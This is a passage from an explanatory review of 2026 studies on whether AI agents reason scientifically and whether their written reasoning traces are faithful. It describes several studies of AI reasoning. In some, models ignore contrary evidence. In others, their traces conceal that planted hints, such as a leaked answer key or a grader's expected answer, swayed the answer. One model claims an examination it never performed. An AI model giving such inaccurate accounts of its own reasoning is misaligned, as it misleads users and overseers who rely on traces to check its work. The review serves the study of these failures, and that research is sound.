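*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) applies the first approach to agents doing scientific tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment, update or commitment (settling on an answer). It then linked the steps, for example to show that a test produced a result or that a result contradicted a hypothesis. The resulting epistemic graph shows what the agent was testing and whether it revised its hypotheses, which a premise graph does not.

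The table draws such a graph for a version of the migraine trace in which the agent opens trial B.

| Step | Label | Content | Links to later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hypothesis | The drug prevents migraine. | Tested by 2 and 4 |
| 2 | Test | Open the report of trial A. | Produces 3 |
| 3 | Evidence | Two fewer migraine days a month | Informs 6 |
| 4 | Test | Open the report of trial B. | Produces 5 |
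| 5 | Evidence | No effect in 900 patients | None |
| 6 | Judgment | The drug removes two migraine days a month. | Informs 7 |
| 7 | Commitment | Recommend the drug. | None |

A program searches the finished graph for patterns. No link leads from step 5 to a later step, so step 5 matches "evidence non-uptake", the pattern for a result that the agent collected but never used. The trace also matches "fixed belief", because the agent never revises its hypothesis.

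In one real trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. It requested a list of molecules with that formula and received 20, including the right one. Claude wrote that it would focus on those with a particular chemical group, but the next molecule it tried has only 16 carbon atoms, so it can't have come from the list.

In another trace, Claude proposed a compound whose simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. It wrote that the proposal must be wrong, then blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation and submitted the same compound as its answer. Ríos-García and colleagues call this pattern "contradiction without repair".

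### Results from eight scientific domains

The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Four involved routine workflows, such as running a molecular simulation or operating a microscope. Three required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution or work out a hidden electrical circuit. The eighth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, fell in between. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or gpt-oss-120b. The graphs cover only 626 traces, all from agents prompted to write out their reasoning.

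| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| The agent left a result unused | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that current agents carry out scientific procedures without reasoning scientifically. How well the figures support this conclusion depends on what the labels measure.

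### Whether an unused result is a fault

Three experts reviewed the graphs of 25 traces and agreed with Claude's annotations 95.7% of the time. They agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa was 0.067, barely above chance. Both figures can be right because the experts accepted nearly every annotation. Two reviewers who each accepted 96% of the items at random would agree 92.3% of the time (0.96² + 0.04²). Most of the annotations are probably sound, but the experts hardly agreed on which ones were wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted kappa of 0.853, but this is calculated by doubling the rate of agreement and subtracting one, so it adds no information.

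More seriously, the experts seem to have reviewed only the links that Claude drew, whereas the 68% figure depends on links that are absent. Claude was instructed to omit a link if it was uncertain. It also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed cases where the agent used a result much later.

The 68% is also the share of traces in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, as Science News explains in *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, not the share of results that went unused. If an agent obtained 20 results and had a 5% chance of leaving each one unused, 64% of its traces would contain an unused result (1 − 0.95²⁰). A careful chemist might do no better, since some tests turn out to be irrelevant, and there are no graphs of human work for comparison. Claude, which did best on the tasks and tended to make the most tool calls, left evidence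 unused in 81% of its traces, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for gpt-oss-120b.

The rate was highest in the routine workflows, at 82%, compared with 66% in synthesis planning and 60% in the domains that required hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues see this as a sign that agents do not adapt their reasoning to the problem. But the labelling rules could also explain the difference. Every tool output counts as evidence, even a message confirming that a file was saved. The rules allow a link from evidence to a hypothesis, a judgment or a commitment, but not to a test. If an agent looks up a crystal structure and feeds it straight into a simulation, it has used the result, but the graph can't record this. The program deleted 2,822 links that the rules did not allow, some of which may have recorded such uses. Agents were also most successful in some of these workflows, so the 82% is weak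 evidence of bad reasoning.

Other patterns have similar problems. The 71% is not an error rate, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. Contradiction without repair, where the agent never resolves a conflict in its trace, is better evidence of a fault. It occurred in 23% of Claude's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of gpt-oss-120b's. These rates are also uncertain, because the appendix contains conflicting figures. For example, its table lists 81% and 77% for unused evidence, but its text gives 88% for both models.

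*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) uses a stricter kind of graph that separates what an agent states from what it does. An agent earns credit for a stated belief or prediction only by acting to test it, so it can't score well by describing hypotheses while running uninformative code. But neither kind of graph contains the correct interpretation of a result.

### Problems with a known answer

The simplest way to know what evidence an agent should have noticed is to plant it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) placed solutions to the tasks in the agents' working environment. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution, but while they saw it in over 90% of attempts, they used the command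 in fewer than 7% of attempts. Some agents may have recognised the solution but avoided it because using it looked like cheating.

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave agents a problem whose evidence had no such ambiguity. Each agent studied an invented organism with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. One component was faulty: a gene was stuck at high or low activity, or a signal was always on. The agent could run up to 31 experiments, in which it could raise, lower or block genes and activate signals. It then had to commit to a diagnosis before trying a treatment, so that it could not infer the cause from a treatment that worked.

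A gene's activity is a number between 0 and 1. Apart from a little random noise, the program updates it with this formula until the whole network settles:

new activity of gene i = σ(β × (Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ + cᵢ + bᵢ))

Here sⱼ is the activity of gene j, and wᵢⱼ is its effect on gene i, positive if it activates gene i and negative if it inhibits it. The other terms are the effect of external signals (cᵢ), gene i's tendency to be active (bᵢ) and the steepness of the response (β). The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1.

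In a simplified case, gene U activates gene D with a weight of 3, and D alone controls a trait. With β set to 1 and no other influences, D's activity is σ(3) ≈ 0.95 if U is stuck at 1, and 1 if D itself is stuck high. The two faults look almost the same, but blocking U distinguishes them, because D then falls to σ(0) = 0.50 if U is the faulty gene and stays at 1 if D is.

Lowering D's activity would help in both cases, so an agent can find a treatment without knowing the cause. On the 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a successful treatment every time but scored only 55% and 35% on diagnosis, respectively.

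### Seeing the evidence and missing the cause

Because Gogleva and colleagues knew each network, they could simulate every possible fault and every experiment, including those the agents never ran. They used these simulations to test possible reasons for the wrong diagnoses in 420 sessions, in which seven models each worked on the same 60 organisms.

Running too few experiments does not by itself explain the agents' wrong diagnoses. Sessions with more experiments than usual for the model led to a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer. Most of the problems were also solvable, since the available experiments could identify the cause in 53 of the 60 organisms.

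In 43 organisms, at least one rival fault produced nearly the same initial traits as the true fault, but an experiment could tell them apart. Agents ran such an experiment before committing to a diagnosis in 91% of the sessions on these organisms, yet they diagnosed only 30% of those cases correctly. They typically ran 16 more experiments after the first informative one, so they had not run out of time.

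The 91% somewhat overstates what the agents knew. A session counts if one experiment distinguished the true fault from one rival, but some organisms had several rivals and needed several experiments. The researchers' main example has a similar weakness. An agent tested gene G008 in three ways, and each result was closer to what the true fault predicted than to what a fault in G008 predicted. The agent still blamed G008 14 experiments later, but none of those results was decisive by the researchers' own threshold. It ran a decisive experiment only after committing to a diagnosis it could no longer change.

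*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced these organisms, describes a clearer failure. A signal that is always on can look like a gene stuck at high activity. An agent can tell them apart by activating the signal, which changes nothing if the signal is already on. Agents ran this test in 36 of the 56 sessions in which a signal was the true cause. Only one of the 56 sessions earned any credit for its diagnosis, and in that session the agent named the right signal but the wrong type of fault.

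Successful agents usually tested the true cause in both directions, for example by raising and lowering a gene's activity. Agents were right in 71% of the sessions in which they did this, compared with 4% of the sessions in which they tested it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may make the cause easier to recognise, or agents that already suspected the right gene may have tested it more thoroughly.

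### Finding the step that fails

To find out why the evidence did not lead to the right diagnosis, Gogleva and colleagues tested the models on parts of the task separately. In the easiest test, a model saw one experimental result, two candidate faults and the predicted result for each. All seven models picked the right fault at least 97% of the time when the result was decisive. When the two predictions were almost identical, the models said that the result could not distinguish between the faults only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually chose the fault whose prediction was numerically closer to the result.

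The researchers then took one real session for each of the 43 organisms, stopped it just before the diagnosis and gave every model the full record up to that point, with one of three levels of help. At the first level, the model received two candidate faults and the predicted result of every experiment in the record under each fault. At the second, it received only the candidates. At the third, it had to name the fault without any candidates. The table shows the share of correct answers, with each model's results from its own investigations for comparison.

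| Model | Candidates and predictions | Candidates only | No help | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

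When the models were given the predictions, their accuracy was 0.88 to 1.00, so they could find a decisive result in a long record and interpret it. When they had to derive the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.74, where guessing between the two candidates would get 0.50. The models apparently had trouble working out what they should have observed if each fault were present.

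An epistemic graph can't locate the failure this precisely. If an agent never comments on a result, the graph looks the same whether the agent overlooked it, thought it irrelevant, or couldn't tell what it implied. If the agent writes "this result fits G008", the graph links the result to a judgment, so the result counts as used even if the judgment is wrong. Researchers who know the network can calculate the correct judgment and supply the missing steps one at a time until the model succeeds.

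The last two columns show that the choice of experiments also mattered. All but one of the records came from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of the organisms from its own experiments and 37% from these records, while Opus diagnosed 58% in both cases.

There are several reasons for caution about the main result:

- **The best possible score is unknown.** The supplied predictions came from the true network, which the models could not see. Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge that several networks can fit the same set of observations, so even a perfect reasoner might not have been able to derive every prediction from the record.
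- **The models had little room to reason.** Each response could contain at most 1,024 tokens (word pieces), and working through a network of 20 genes may take far more.
- **One result is odd.** Qwen 3.5 named the fault correctly 77% of the time without help but chose it from two candidates only 53% of the time, although choosing should be easier. Offering a plausible rival may have misled it.

When the researchers repeated the first two tests with records from Qwen 3.5, accuracy was again much higher with the predictions (0.84 to 0.95) than without them (0.37 to 0.72), so the pattern does not depend on Opus's style of investigation. According to a note added to *LUCA* in November 2026, later software fixes affect some of its results, which is a further source of uncertainty.

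In the migraine example, the corresponding step is to ask what trial B would have found if the drug removed two migraine days a month. With 900 patients, it should have shown a clear benefit. A user could have a model write down what each explanation predicts before it reads a result. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes a related procedure, in which an agent labels how each observation bears on each hypothesis and then updates its degree of belief in all of them. Both methods make evidence harder to overlook, but they still rely on the model to work out what a hypothesis predicts.

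### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent can also use its evidence to find a solution that works, then explain it in a way that the same evidence contradicts. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism". Coding agents received a simulation of a light detector in ice and had to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light arrives. One good measure is the share of an event's photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first.

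Eulig ran 20 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and found this fault in four. In three of those four, the agent had calculated a slightly different measure, the share of photons in the first 20–25% of the event's own time range.

| Measure | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the first part of the event's time range | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Share in the first part of the event's time range | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
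| Share within a nanosecond of the first photon | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The agents' measure separated the particles well at 10 metres. They attributed this to light from electrons being more concentrated at the start, but the last row shows the opposite. Electrons produced about eight times as many photons, and a few late photons stretched the time range so much that most of the others fell in its first part. The agents had the data to discover this but never did the calculation.

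In the fourth session, Eulig gave the agent background information that included a false claim. The agent tested the claim and correctly rejected it. It then chose a different measure and justified it by saying that muon light has an inherent spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own results gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres. An agent may therefore revise one belief in response to evidence and still ignore evidence against another.

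Eulig proposes a check that needs only the agent's claim and some trustworthy data. The auditor uses the explanation to predict results under conditions that the agent did not use to support it, then compares the prediction with data from those conditions. In the migraine example, trial B would supply such data.

Eulig found seven cases of this fault, counting three sessions with Gemini models. The check caught four. The other three were the ones with the misleading time range. Eulig caught them by calculating the better measure on the same data, but this requires knowing that measure in advance. Eulig designed both checks after identifying the seven cases, so catching them all does not show how well the checks would work on new ones. A wrong explanation can also pass if its predictions happen to hold in all the conditions tested.

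Asking agents to challenge their own conclusions had mixed results. When agents followed a five-step procedure that included asking what could be wrong, none of five Claude sessions had the fault, but both Gemini sessions did. The procedure also required agents to test three distances, so the self-criticism may not explain Claude's improvement.

The study is small, and Eulig alone classified the sessions. For Gemini, the full text of *Position* gives three cases in eight sessions, but the abstract on the conference website gives four. This is probably because the full text classifies one session separately, as both its result and its explanation were wrong.

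### When the trace and the evidence disagree

Agents often receive new information after they have written down a conclusion. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested whether the new evidence or the old reasoning determines the answer. For questions with supporting passages from Wikipedia, they made a second version of each passage that supported a different answer, for example by changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. A model wrote a reasoning trace based on one version and then received the other version before answering. Its answer showed whether it had followed the trace or the new passage.

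The researchers asked for the answer in two ways. In a "continuation", the old trace came after the new passage as the model's own thinking, and the model answered immediately. In a "separate call", a new request contained the trace as text, followed by the new passage. The table shows results for HotpotQA, one of two question sets. The last two columns show how much the trace raised accuracy when it agreed with the passage.

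| Model | Followed new evidence, continuation | Followed new evidence, separate call | Gain from trace, continuation | Gain from trace, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 points | 3.7 points |

Given the same trace and passage, gpt-oss-20b followed the new evidence about three times as often in a separate call. A test that only deleted the trace and measured the lost accuracy would have found no difference between the two methods. A tester has to make the trace and the evidence disagree to detect this failure.

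For two of the three models, most of the improvement came from the order of the inputs. Agent developers could therefore place new evidence after the old reasoning. Having the model reason again also corrected most conflicts, but telling it to verify the old trace did not. Adding irrelevant passages made the problem worse for some models. With them, Qwen3-14B followed the evidence in 45.5% of separate calls instead of 60.1%.

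Ríos-García and colleagues found a similar effect in scientific tasks when they gave agents most of a failed earlier run to continue from. Success fell to 12% or less when the agents had to identify ions and molecules, but stayed at 40% or more when they had to train a model to predict material properties. The old reasoning may have misled the agents, but in the ion task they also had less of the sample left for new tests.

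### The models tested

None of these studies includes the strongest models available in late 2026.

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Ríos-García and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b |
| Gogleva and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3.5 |
| Eulig | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
| Li and colleagues | Six Qwen and Gemma models, gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

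One of the three models tested on the benchmark from Ríos-García and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model, so Science News was not quite right to report that no one had yet tried agents with reasoning models on it. gpt-oss-120b left evidence unused far less often than the other two models but had the highest rate of untested hypotheses, at 72%.

Newer or larger models would probably do better on some of these tests, but the improvement may be uneven. GPT-5.1 diagnosed fewer organisms from its own experiments than the older GPT-4.1. In continuations on HotpotQA, the smallest Qwen3 model followed new evidence 8.7% of the time, and the largest only 21.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, followed the new evidence in 58.4% of separate calls. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b followed it more often, although each model answered a different set of questions.

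## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Critics, solvers and epistemic graphs all start from the text of a trace. If the model reached its answer in some other way, these methods check an argument that the model did not use.

Suppose the user in the migraine example begins by writing, "My sister says this drug takes away two migraine days a month." The model adopts her figure, then writes five steps that cite trial A to support it. A critic can rightly object that step 4 ignores trial B. But correcting step 4 might not change the answer, because the answer never depended on it, and a figure in another user's prompt might sway the model just as easily.

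The trace in this example is unfaithful because it does not describe the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process in full, and detectors that read a model's activations give only partial clues. Many researchers therefore change the question or the trace and see how the model responds. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no gold-standard measure of faithfulness exists when the model's real reasoning is unknown, so all these tests are proxies.

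### Planting a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions along with worked examples whose correct answer was always the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning justified the choice in detail but never mentioned the pattern.

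In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test on 12 open reasoning models. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from exams in 57 academic subjects and from a set of graduate-level science problems. Each model answered each question once without a hint and six times with a hint. The six hints were different, but all pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. That makes 12 × 498 × 7 = 41,832 runs.

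Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. One hint only moved that option to the top of the list, so Young excluded it from the main analysis. The other five hints changed 10,276 of 29,880 answers, or about a third. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning trace for each changed answer relied openly on the hint, a stricter test than whether the trace mentioned it.

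| Hint | Switched answers | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% |

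The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. Some of the switches may have been due to chance, since each model was given each version only once.

Chen, Benton and colleagues, who introduced these six kinds of hint in 2025, had found much lower rates of acknowledgement, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that the difference is due to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

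The choice of judge alone can change the result considerably. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 traces in two other ways. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%, and the same search followed by a vote among three models gave 82.6%. For the professor hint, the search and vote gave 97.3%, compared with Claude's 53.9%. Nearly all these traces mentioned the professor, but many then gave an argument that did not appear to rest on the professor's opinion. The ranking of models changed too, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by another.

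A user may not see the part of the trace that mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 switched answers, the model's thinking mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, so an outside critic has to work from a summary or the answer alone.

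### Unfaithful or incomplete?

A trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than misleading, because a few sentences can't list everything that influenced a computation spread across billions of parameters. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make this objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replying to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues.

The researchers tested three models with three to eight billion parameters. At least 80% of the traces for switched answers were unfaithful by the hint test. But when the researchers replaced those traces with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint. Many of the traces that failed the hint test had therefore affected the answer.

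Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With 16 attempts, gemma-3-4b produced at least one trace that acknowledged the professor's opinion about 90% of the time. The figure stayed below 50% for the other two models, and the extra attempts hardly increased acknowledgment of two less conspicuous hints. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a user normally reads only one trace. If each trace had a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 attempts would include at least one such trace 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶).

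A hint can also influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it. The researchers used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate stage, and found that some of the influence of unmentioned hints passed through the written steps. In the migraine example, the sister's remark might lead the model to write about trial A and skip trial B, and those steps might then lead it to answer "two days". A critic would be examining an argument the model used, but couldn't tell from the trace why the argument was one-sided.

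Models can usually report a hint when asked about it. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they mentioned hints unprompted in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but in 99.4% they said afterwards, when asked, that they had noticed the hint. This shows only that the models could find the hint when asked, not that it had influenced their answers.

### Cutting short, altering and rewording the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning trace instead of the question. They sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and ran four tests.

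| Test | Change | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the trace off after each sentence and ask for the answer | The answer is the same without the remaining steps |
| Added mistake | Put an error in one sentence and have the model write the rest | The answer is the same despite the error |
| Paraphrase | Reword the beginning and have the model write the rest | Accuracy drops, so the wording may have carried hidden information |
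| Filler | Replace the trace with dots | Accuracy rises as much as with a real trace, so the words may not matter |

Rewording the written reasoning made little difference, and replacing it with dots brought no gain in accuracy, so neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computing time seemed to explain why the reasoning helped.

In the other two tests, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model was 96% accurate on the easiest science set with or without a trace, while on algebra the trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. A model probably relies more on its written steps when it can't answer without them. But on a set of logic questions, the trace often changed the answer while raising accuracy by only one percentage point, so a trace can influence an answer without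 improving it.

In one algebra problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model got 6%. Because 6% was not one of the answer options, the model chose 4.67%, which shows that the written figure affected its answer.

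An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have corrected the inserted error without writing the correction down, or it may have reached the answer another way. A model that has memorized the square root of 144 will still answer 12 if someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. Some of these steps may have been checks of work that was already correct, so deleting them would not change the answer.

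Barez and colleagues warn that a changed answer can be misleading too, because an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write itself. The answer might change because the text is strange rather than because the deleted step mattered.

### Asking the question both ways

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) describe a test that requires no hints or edited traces in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They compiled 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare the same two things in opposite orders, such as whether film X came out later than film Y and whether Y came out later than X. The correct answer is "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other.

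Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second. A critic who saw only one of the traces might accept its standard for comparing places, but the two standards are incompatible.

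The researchers sampled ten answers per question. They called a pair unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These rates cannot be compared with those from hint tests, which count only answers that a hint has changed.

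Ambiguous questions had inflated earlier estimates. After the researchers filtered the questions more strictly, the estimates fell from 3.2–19.6% across models to 0.04–13.5%. The wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls, such as a film's release date, and the trace could then accurately reflect a wrong belief. But in the median model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs had different arguments based on the same facts, which differences in recall can't explain.

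Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unacknowledged shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But it had tried just one set of numbers for n = 2 before ruling out every larger n "after careful examination of the constraints". In a new conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

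### Labels for individual traces

Most of these tests give a rate for a model, but a user wants to know whether a particular trace is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven detectors on more than 1,000 traces that two experts labelled for faithfulness. The traces come from four models and cover logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. The table shows F1 scores for six of the detectors, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and subject.

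| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| A model judges the whole trace | 62 |
| A model judges each step | 55 |
| Added mistake | 45 |
| Early answering | 41 |
| Paraphrase | 40 |
| Random guessing | 32 |

Model judges did best, but the labels favour them. The experts who labelled the traces couldn't observe the models' computation, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps and selective explanations. A judge that reads the same text is likely to notice the same signs. If a trace looked convincing but had no effect on the answer, the experts would probably have labelled it faithful, and early answering would have lost points for correctly flagging it. The scores therefore measure how well each detector agrees with expert readers rather than how well it detects unfaithfulness.

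The experts labelled as unfaithful 23% of the traces with correct answers (185 of 790) and 52% of those with wrong answers (204 of 393). Some of this difference may come from the labelling rules, which count contradictions and gaps in the logic as signs of unfaithfulness. As Shen and colleagues point out, a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

### Measuring only correctly answered questions

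Researchers sometimes discard wrong answers before measuring faithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues did this in the Putnam study because a bad step that leads to a wrong answer is more likely to be an ordinary mistake. The resulting rate describes only correct answers and may differ from the rate for all answers.

Pan and Pan (2026) measured this difference in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They gave 1,000 arithmetic tasks, each with a chain of operations, to GLM-5.3. They then changed one intermediate value in each task and asked the model again. They counted the model as faithful on a task if it answered the changed version correctly.

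| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| All tasks | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

Faithfulness is 507 ÷ 1,000 = 50.7% on all tasks but 299 ÷ 515 = 58.1% on those the model originally got right. The gap follows from a general formula:

gap = Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1)

A is 1 if the model passed the faithfulness test and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Cov(A, C) is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to occur together. Here the gap is (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) ÷ 0.515 ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. It would be zero if faithfulness and correctness were unrelated, and negative if unfaithful shortcuts produced correct answers more often than faithful reasoning.

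Discarding wrong answers leaves a larger share of easy tasks. GLM-5.3 got 75% of the tasks with one changeable operation right and passed the faithfulness test on 92% of them. With eight such operations, the figures were 36% and 42%. The number of operations accounted for about 43% of the gap, and the rest is unexplained. Three other models also had positive gaps, of 1.6 to 6.0 points, though two of these could easily be due to chance.

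The formula holds for any yes-or-no measure of faithfulness, but the measure in this experiment is doubtful. Pan and Pan changed the task rather than the model's trace. A right answer to the changed task shows that the model could do the new calculation, but not that its written steps produced the answer, and a wrong answer may be a simple mistake. The measure therefore partly reflects skill at arithmetic, and that alone would make it rise with accuracy.

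### Judging the model or judging the argument

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. In their example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the trace would try to fix the wrong fault. The researchers also used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers. By its count, 217 made central claims that depend on the trace describing the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

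If a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, checking the steps doesn't reliably show how the model reasons, so it doesn't reliably predict how the model will handle the next question. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that people can trust a model only if it is right for the right reasons.

One view is that people can assess a written argument on its merits, whatever produced it. When the Lean community confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the independent checkers received only the proof, so how Levent Alpöge and Claude had found it did not affect the check. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical version of this view, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justifies it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can still check the justification and use it. Barez and colleagues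 respond that the doctor may come to trust the model too much, and that good justifications can hide systematic errors in how the model chooses diagnoses.

Both claims can be true because they concern different uses of the trace. An engineer needs a faithful trace to repair the model, while a reader checking whether a conclusion follows needs a sound argument.

The reply works best for proofs, which contain everything a reader needs to check them. An argument from evidence also depends on what the writer left out, and a model that started from the sister's figure would tend to omit trial B. A reader who knew where the answer came from would have a reason to search for other trials.

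Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are often more useful for discounting answers than for certifying them. A bad step is a reason to distrust the answer, but a trace with no visible errors may still omit something that decided it. How much this matters probably varies by task. Some researchers argue that models can't solve hard problems without writing out the steps, which fits Lanham and colleagues' results on algebra.

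### Four combinations

In the table below, "sound" means that an argument meets the standard for its kind, which need not be deductive validity.

| Argument | Trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | The model writes that a large blinded trial found no effect, so the drug probably doesn't help most patients. Without trial B, it gives a different answer. |
| Sound | Unfaithful | The model writes the same argument but gives the same answer without trial B. It was agreeing with a user who had called the drug useless. |
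| Unsound | Faithful | The model writes that the drug removes two days a month because trial A found two fewer days. If trial A's report is changed to three days, it answers three. |
| Unsound | Unfaithful | The model writes the same argument but still answers two when trial A's report is changed to three. It was repeating the sister's figure. |

A model can give a sound but unfaithful account of even simple arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the description leaves out the stored pattern. The Putnam solution is an unsound argument in an unfaithful trace, because the model wrote that it had done an examination but never showed it.

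Shen and colleagues sorted traces by whether the answer was correct. An unsound argument can reach a correct answer, so their counts can't show how common each combination is.

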